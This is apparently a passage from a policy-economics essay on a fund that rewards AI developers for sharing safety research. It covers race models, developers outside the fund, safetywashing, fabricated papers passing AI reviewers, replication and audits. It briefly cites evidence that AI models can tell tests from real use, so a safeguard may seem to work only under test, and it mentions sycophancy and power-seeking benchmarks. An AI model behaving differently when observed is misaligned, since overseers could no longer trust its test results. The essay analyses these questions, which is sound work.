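With a *u* of 3 and a *v* of 1.5, rewarders have the advantage once *q* exceeds 44 percent. Yet cautious developers that never reward always do better than rewarders, because they get help without slowing down to help others. The population cycles from caution to carelessness to rewarding and back to caution. Han and colleagues thus find second-order free riding in a race with no fund. Rewarders are rare in their simulations, but they make safe development more common because they beat careless developers and are then replaced by cautious ones.

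Penalties, which slow careless rivals down, worked at least as well as rewards in most of the dilemma range. Rewards did better only when they required a large sacrifice from the giver and were worth much more to the recipient. When the risk was low, however, penalties could suppress fast development that would have benefited everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) addresses this by letting pairs of developers promise to act safely and punishing only those who break the promise.

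Han and colleagues added a strategy that starts cautiously and then copies its rival's last move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it made no difference here because a developer that turns careless only after its rival has done so is already behind and loses the prize. Conditional cooperation can thus protect yearly payments into a fund, where each year brings some benefit, and still fail in a short race that one company wins outright.

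These results depend on the disaster ruining only the developer that took the risk. In a shared catastrophe, cautious companies lose everything too. The model also involves two developers at a time, drawn from a population whose members imitate the successful ones, so it has some of the same mismatch with a handful of real companies as the reward fund model.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race. In each of at least five rounds, the 338 participants they analyzed chose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but found no difference. Players' general attitude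 to risk didn't predict their choices either.

In the two fullest statistical models, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9. The effect of being behind, which the paper's title refers to, is less certain, because it was statistically significant in only one of the two models and this part of the analysis was exploratory. Players also tended to switch to safety after a safe move by the opponent, so people who copy a rival's carelessness could also copy its restraint. Language models may be poor stand-ins for such players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which extends the game to more than two companies, reports that frontier models adopt extreme policies.

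*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a recent paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, bears on what happens to the money. In its model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Extra resources always bring advanced AI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the number of companies. Below a critical number, success is on average worth having for the company that achieves it. Above it, companies race even though they expect success to be bad for them, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them anyway, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

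Extra resources can improve safety in markets with few companies, because each can spend more on both safety and capabilities, but they reduce safety in crowded markets. A reward fund that pays in cash or computing time could therefore make a crowded race more dangerous, even as it gets companies to share research. The fund could require members to spend rewards on safety, but a company that would have spent that much on safety anyway could move its own money to capabilities.

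The models disagree about whether one company's caution leads its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the winner's prize is large enough compared with what each surviving company keeps regardless. The prize must be more than three times as large with three companies, and more than fifteen times as large with five. Otherwise, rivals speed up. A developer that keeps paying into the fund in the hope that others will follow takes a similar risk.

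Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a company may delay a product to learn from a competitor's experience with a similar one, so rivalry doesn't always speed up releases. The company that releases first then supplies safety information to everyone but bears the risk itself. A fund that rewarded incident findings would compensate it for some of that risk, but might also encourage companies to release their models too early.

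### Developers outside the fund

A fund among five American companies can't bind a sixth company in another country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. In the earlier example, each careless developer has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Two careless outsiders would then have a 36 percent chance of causing at least one, even if every member of the fund were careful.

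Careless outsiders also weaken the members' own reason to be careful. If care costs a tenth of the benefit and there are three careless outsiders, the last member to adopt care still gains, because it raises the chance of avoiding disaster by just over 10 percentage points. With four careless outsiders, as in the earlier example, care is no longer worth its cost.

The fund's finances are safer, because outsiders that share no research receive no money from it and so don't reduce anyone's payout. But they do get the published research. If three outsiders each gain as much as a member from a dollar of research, and members see them as rivals too, the net cost of sharing that dollar of research rises from 64 cents to 82 cents when *θ* is 0.1. The reward would have to be larger to compensate.

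American developers worry most about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that companies and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to Chinese developers, whose open-weight models were closing the gap. This concern applies less to a reward fund than to a pause, because the fund's members don't agree to slow down. It also isn't a loss if an outsider uses a published method to make its models safer. The concern applies mainly to safety research that also improves capabilities, which the fund could let members share only among themselves.

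The fund could also admit foreign developers. An open-weight developer in another country could qualify by publishing useful safety research, without a treaty or an inspection of its data centers. The main obstacle would be political, because an American company paying into the fund could end up subsidizing a Chinese rival.

Countries may not be complete rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading country and a laggard, each of which receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if the other does. It argues that self-interest could lead both to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The smaller the winner's advantage *W*, the less either country can gain by taking risks to win. The same would be true of companies. A fund also needs much less agreement than a moratorium.

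### Does safety sell?

Some developers may share safety research without a reward because doing so is good for business. The Civitas Institute argues that competition can produce well-behaved AI if customers understand the risks of the products they choose. It says their understanding is arguably improving as researchers publish more about how models behave and laws such as California's SB 53 require companies to disclose safety information. Felstead also accepts that safety may be somewhat profitable if the market demands it or companies fear costly regulation, but he warns that intense competition may distort the calculation.

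In models of user trust, customers are more useful as a complement to regulation than as a replacement for it. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), safe development depends on users who trust developers only when regulators are effective, because users who adopt everything give developers no reason to be careful. The paper also considers whether journalists and other commentators could act as a "soft" regulator by investigating companies. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with the same developer repeatedly and can monitor what its systems do. Safe development becomes more attractive as the punishment for unsafe behavior gets stronger, and unsafe strategies can persist when enforcement is weak.

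Customers can also judge some kinds of safety much better than others. A business will notice if a model invents facts or leaks its data, but it can't tell from daily use whether the model would help an expert build a weapon. Most of the people harmed by such a weapon would not be customers.

Even when customers want safer models, companies may have no reason to share their safety research. A developer that wins customers by having the safest model loses that advantage when its rivals adopt the same methods. Commercial demand can therefore increase safety research while reducing how much of it companies publish. The exceptions are cases where one company's accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry, where a common standard is useful only if others adopt it, or where publishing helps a company recruit researchers and reassure regulators.

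Companies that share for such reasons create a problem for the fund because they count as contributors and draw rewards like everyone else. Suppose three of the five developers would share research anyway and the multiplier is 2.5. The number of contributors then exceeds the multiplier before anyone has paid in, so no company gains by making the first payment. As a result, the fund never starts, and the two developers that would share only for a reward don't get one.

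Rewarding only companies that pay would let the fund start, but it would be expensive for the donor. Five $10 million payments would require $75 million a year from the donor, and $45 million of that would go to the three companies whose research the donor could have had for free.

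## What happens when contributions are hard to verify?

It is easier to verify who has paid into the fund than who has contributed useful safety research. A bookkeeper can confirm in minutes that five developers each transferred $10 million. But if each developer submits a method for detecting deception in AI models, someone has to read five papers, run the code and judge whether the results are true, new and relevant to safety.

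Rewarding only companies that pay into the fund doesn't solve this problem. With a multiplier of 2.5, a company that pays in $10 million and spends another $10 million on research collects $25 million, for a gain of $5 million. If it instead spent $2 million on something that merely looked like safety research and still collected $25 million, it would gain $13 million.

### How to contribute nothing useful

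The easiest way to fake a contribution is to relabel capability work as safety research. A developer that has trained a more accurate model can present the improvement as progress on truthfulness, with no extra work beyond the write-up. Trivial results are nearly as easy to produce. A company could run an old test on a minor update to its model, or repeat a rival's experiment with small changes and present it as new.

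Companies can also submit accurate results while withholding the most important ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, finds serious problems in three and publishes the other 17. Reviewers could check all 17 results and find no errors in them. Equal shares encourage this because one acceptable contribution earns the full reward. A company has no reason to submit a finding that would embarrass it or help a rival if a less revealing one also qualifies.

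Some claims are hard to check because only the developer can test them. A company might report that its monitoring system catches 95 percent of attempts to disable the safeguards in a model it hasn't released, and rivals can't repeat that test. Public access to a model only partly solves the problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety tests for AI agents, states that other researchers can repeat its analysis from saved logs, but that rerunning the tests requires credentials and depends on model versions that outsiders can't fully pin down.

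Even an honest developer may report a wrong result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities in AI models, including the ability to distinguish tests from real use. A developer could therefore report that a safeguard works without knowing that it works only during tests.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting an improvement in capabilities as an advance in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how much room there was for it. They combined results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of about two dozen chat models. They then checked whether the models with the highest capability scores also ranked highest on safety benchmarks:

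| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 78% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37% |
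| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behavior in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests that measure nearly the same thing. A developer could therefore expect to score better on TruthfulQA just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on the tests with negative figures, so nobody could pass off ordinary progress as an improvement on them.

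The models in that study are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, is more closely related to reasoning ability than to results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. Safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked models differently, so a company can choose the test that makes its model look best.

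A program may get a high score on a safety benchmark without exercising any judgment. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. About 53 percent are unsafe. The main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 53 percent of the time, for a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

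None of this proves that a particular company has submitted a sham. A test that tracks capabilities across many models can still help compare one model before and after a change. Ren and colleagues cite the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, it had a 95.5 percent correlation with plain accuracy, but it may still be a fair way to compare methods on a single model. A reward fund could therefore require before-and-after results on the same model, along with its capability scores.

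That rule would catch a company that had only trained a bigger model. But rejecting anything that also improved capabilities would exclude some useful safety work and could favor weak models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that GPT-5 may rate as less safe than GPT-2 because, unlike GPT-2, it can help design weapons.

### Filler is getting cheaper

AI has made it much easier to produce something that resembles research. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, ran an AI-text detector on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The detector gave 273 of 969 papers its maximum score. The results depend heavily on the detector's settings. When it examined shorter passages, the share of papers scoring at least 90 percent fell from 43 to 13 percent. A high score also doesn't mean that a paper is wrong, but the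 organizers objected that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" onto reviewers.

Publishers in other fields have the same problem with trivial results. The scientific publisher Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a year because they were simple queries of public data (康, 2026, *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*). The largest preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, recently capped how many one person can submit (Jones, 2026, *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?*).

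In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, picked ten papers that were heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk. Seven conversations took place. In three, the authors couldn't answer basic questions about their own work, and in another three they struggled with technical details. In the remaining one, the author answered everything, but the paper turned out to contain a major error. Shah chose papers he already doubted, so these results don't show how common the problem is. The exercise took him 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, according to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026).

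Shah also helped develop an automated version. In *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026), 31 researchers answered AI-generated questions about one of their own papers and one they hadn't written. A randomly chosen test on a researcher's own paper would score higher than a randomly chosen test on someone else's about 90 percent of the time. But the best cutoff would wrongly flag around 20 percent of real authors.

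An exam like this would do little for a reward fund, because a frontier developer's researchers would understand their own filler. Payan and colleagues acknowledge that "a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence". But the fund might receive five contributions a year, compared with thousands at a journal, so experts could spend weeks on each.

Automating the review would be riskier. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had an AI system write papers about experiments that never happened, then gave them to three AI reviewers. The researchers set the acceptance threshold to match the 32 percent acceptance rate at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. The reviewers accepted between 32 and 67 percent of the fabricated papers, depending on which tactic the system used to make them persuasive. Exaggerating the results worked best. Reviewers often noticed signs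 of fabrication but still gave the paper a passing score.

Those reviewers were 2025 models that read each paper once and couldn't run any code. Newer models should review better, but they can also write better fakes. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, July 2026) still described AI review as a possible solution with its own problems.

### How accurate does the checking have to be?

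Sasaki and Uchida assume that the fund always pays the right companies. The simple illustration below builds on their payoffs but allows for mistakes. It does not come from their paper.

Suppose reviewers accept real research with probability *s* and a sham with probability *f*. Real research costs *c*, a sham costs *d*, and each accepted contribution receives a payout of *R*. If *B* is constant and the company has already decided whether to pay into the fund, its expected gains from the two kinds of work are

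$$\text{real research: } sR - c \qquad\qquad \text{sham: } fR - d$$

Real research is the better choice if

$$(s-f)R > c-d$$

and it beats submitting nothing if

$$sR > c$$

The gap *s* − *f* measures how well reviewers can distinguish real work from shams. It is 1 if they never make a mistake and 0 if they accept both equally often.

In the earlier example, research costs 0.1 and the multiplier is 2.5. Let a sham cost 0.02. With five contributors, the payout depends on how many of them also pay into the fund:

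| Funders among the five | Payout per contribution | Real research beats a sham if *s* − *f* exceeds | Real research beats doing nothing if *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Impossible |

As companies stop paying into the fund, it has to check contributions more accurately to keep attracting research. With only two funders left, even perfect checking isn't enough, because the payout no longer exceeds the cost of the research. Sham contributions are still profitable at that point if more than one in five passes the check, so the fund can keep attracting them after it has stopped attracting research.

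Sham contributions that are accepted also speed up the decline. Each one takes a share of the fund, so a funder gets back less of what it paid in.

Reviewers' mistakes can also prevent the fund from starting. The first company to share research and pay in spends 0.2, and it receives 0.25 only if the reviewers accept its work, so it needs an *s* above 0.8 to profit on average. Refunding its payment after a rejection would lower that figure to 0.67. But a refund would also make shams less risky to try, raising the gap needed to discourage them from 0.32 to 0.53.

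The results from *BadScientist* allow a rough comparison. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues mixed 50 real papers with 50 fabricated ones and had the AI reviewers flag the fakes, either as part of a full review or as their only task. Counting every paper without a flag as accepted gives these values:

| Reviewer and task | Real papers accepted (*s*) | Fabricated papers accepted (*f*) | Gap |
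|---|---|---|---|
| o3, full review | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| o3, detection only | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, full review | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1, detection only | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| o4-mini, full review | 0.92 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| o4-mini, detection only | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.10 |

Only o3's full review would be good enough, and only if all five developers paid into the fund. With four funders, it would fall just short.

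The required gap depends on the costs of real research and filler. Relabelled capability work costs almost nothing extra, so with five funders the gap has to exceed 0.40 instead of 0.32. But AI makes both real research and filler cheaper, and if both costs fell by half, the required gap would too.

Checking matters less when a company can use its own research. In the linear game with a public-good multiplier of 3, a company recovers 0.06 of the 0.1 it spends on real research and nothing from sham research. With five funders, a gap of 0.08 is then enough. Checking matters most for contributions that do little for the contributor, such as a report of an embarrassing accident.

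### Paying for what an accountant can count

The fund could avoid judging research by paying for its inputs, such as researchers' salaries or computing time. Companies already keep records of this spending, so they would bear most of the cost of verification, and the fund would only need an accountant to inspect the records. An inspection would expose a company that had no safety team, but not one that relabelled other work as safety research, because an invoice for computing time doesn't show whether the company used it to make a model safer or just better.

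Rewarding measurable inputs also distorts what researchers do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output and its workers respond strongly to incentives. Most jobs involve several tasks, and if an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, workers neglect the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to spend more time on test practice and less on encouraging curiosity.

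A safety team faces a similar choice between running standard tests and investigating why a model did something strange. If the fund paid $1,000 for each day of testing and nothing for investigation, the company would give up $1,000 in rewards for every day the team spent investigating. The team would run more tests and be less likely to find a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

Equal shares limit this distortion. Once a company has made one acceptable contribution, it earns nothing more by running a hundredth test or publishing a tenth paper, so the reward resembles a fixed wage. This is an argument for keeping the equal split, even though it seems unfair to companies that contribute more. The drawback is that companies have no reason to do more than the minimum.

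### Having someone else repeat the work

Replication tests the result itself. Rivals are well placed to do it because they have the expertise, computing power and advanced models, and they need to try a method anyway before adopting it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's public models.

But rivals who judge a company's research can also profit from rejecting it. If five funders share a payout of $125 million, each receives $25 million. If four reject the fifth's research and split its share, each gains another $6.25 million. The fund could remove this temptation by giving any rejected company's share to outside researchers.

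The opposite danger is that members approve one another's sham contributions. If all five submitted shams, each would save $8 million, and the donor would spend $75 million and get no research. The members would also lose the benefit of one another's research, so they would come out ahead only if each contribution was worth less than $1.6 million to each member. The risk is therefore greatest for research that members don't value much, which may include work that mainly protects the public.

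A public institute has no share in the payout and could replicate results at taxpayers' expense. It would still need access to the developer's model, preferably a copy that the developer couldn't change after the original test. Its government's priorities would also influence which results it checked first.

The fund would need to replicate only some contributions. Suppose ordinary review passes every submission, while replication always distinguishes real research from shams. If the fund replicates a random third of contributions, all real research passes and so do two thirds of shams. The gap in pass rates is then one third, which is just enough with five funders. With three funders, the fund would have to replicate more than half.

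If each replication costs $2 million, the expected cost of checking is about $3.2 million a year with five funders and $5.3 million with three. The payout also falls from $125 million with five funders to $75 million with three, so checking rises from under 3 percent of the payout to about 7 percent. Deposits could lower the cost. If a company that submitted a sham also lost a $25 million deposit, replicating about one contribution in six would be enough with five funders. But real research sometimes fails to replicate too, and an honest company might not want to risk its deposit on an uncertain result.

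Someone has to do the replicating, and companies may try to leave that to others as well. Academic conferences already have this problem because reviewers are almost always unpaid (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). The 2026 ICLR conference relied on 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people (ICLR, 2026). When ICLR compared its lists of authors and reviewers, it found that about 20 percent of submissions came from teams that supplied no reviewer. The reward fund could avoid this by making replication a condition of membership or by counting it as a contribution. As a precedent, TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* list reproducibility studies among the kinds of work the journal publishes.

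Replication favors research that others can repeat quickly and cheaply, such as a jailbreak test that runs overnight on a public model. It works less well for a two-year study of how a model's behavior changed during training, and details of how a model could help someone make a virus may be too dangerous to give to several replicators.

### Paying after a result proves useful

The fund could wait two or three years and then award prizes for results that other developers had adopted. Filler would rarely win, because other developers have no reason to use it. They would also do much of the checking at no cost to the fund, since they would be trying the methods for their own purposes.

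Waiting makes the reward less valuable to the company doing the research. Suppose a prize arrives after two years and the company sees a 20 percent chance each year that the race will end and make the prize worthless. The prize is then worth only 64 percent of its face value. With five funders, a payout of 0.25 is worth 0.16 to the company, which is still more than the research costs. With three funders, a payout of 0.15 is worth 0.096, which is less than the research costs even if the judges make no mistakes. A small developer might also be unable to wait two years for the money.

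Prizes reward success that people can see. A warning that persuades every company to abandon a dangerous training method leaves no product, and a safeguard against a rare catastrophe may never be needed, so no one may see whether it works. Rivals are also most likely to adopt safety methods that improve their models' performance, so basing rewards on adoption would bring back some of the safetywashing problem.

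Companies might also hide which methods they had adopted. If the prize money came out of a common pot, crediting a rival's research would leave less for everyone else. The fund would need to inspect members' systems or rely on judges who could recognize a method's influence even if the company didn't admit it. Someone would have to pay those judges, and the judges' reputations would depend on picking winners that looked sensible at the time.

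### Letting an auditor look inside

If developers have to log every safety test before running it, an outside auditor can find results that a company has held back by comparing the log with what was published. In the example with 20 tests, this would reveal the three missing ones. Internal plans could also reveal relabelling, for instance if a company's engineers had described a "safety" project as a product improvement until the company applied for the reward.

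NeurIPS is trying a modest version of this. For 123 borderline position papers, it required authors to provide a version history showing what they had written before and after using AI, or risk rejection. The organizers put the burden of proof on authors because they thought the research community should not have to do the work of telling responsible users from careless ones. A reward fund could similarly refuse to pay for results without records, which would shift much of the work of verification to the companies seeking a reward.

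Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and an auditor that depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The fund could instead hire the auditors itself, perhaps from among those the planned Standards Authority certifies. At $500,000 per company, auditing five developers would cost $2.5 million a year, or 2 percent of a $125 million payout.

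Auditors can confirm that a company did the work and disclosed the results, but they may be no better than anyone else at judging whether the results are useful. Companies would also learn to write internal documents with the auditor in mind.

A more serious distortion is that a company that has to disclose every test in its log may avoid tests that could reveal problems. The fund could require a minimum set of tests, but researchers would then have less time for problems that aren't on the list.
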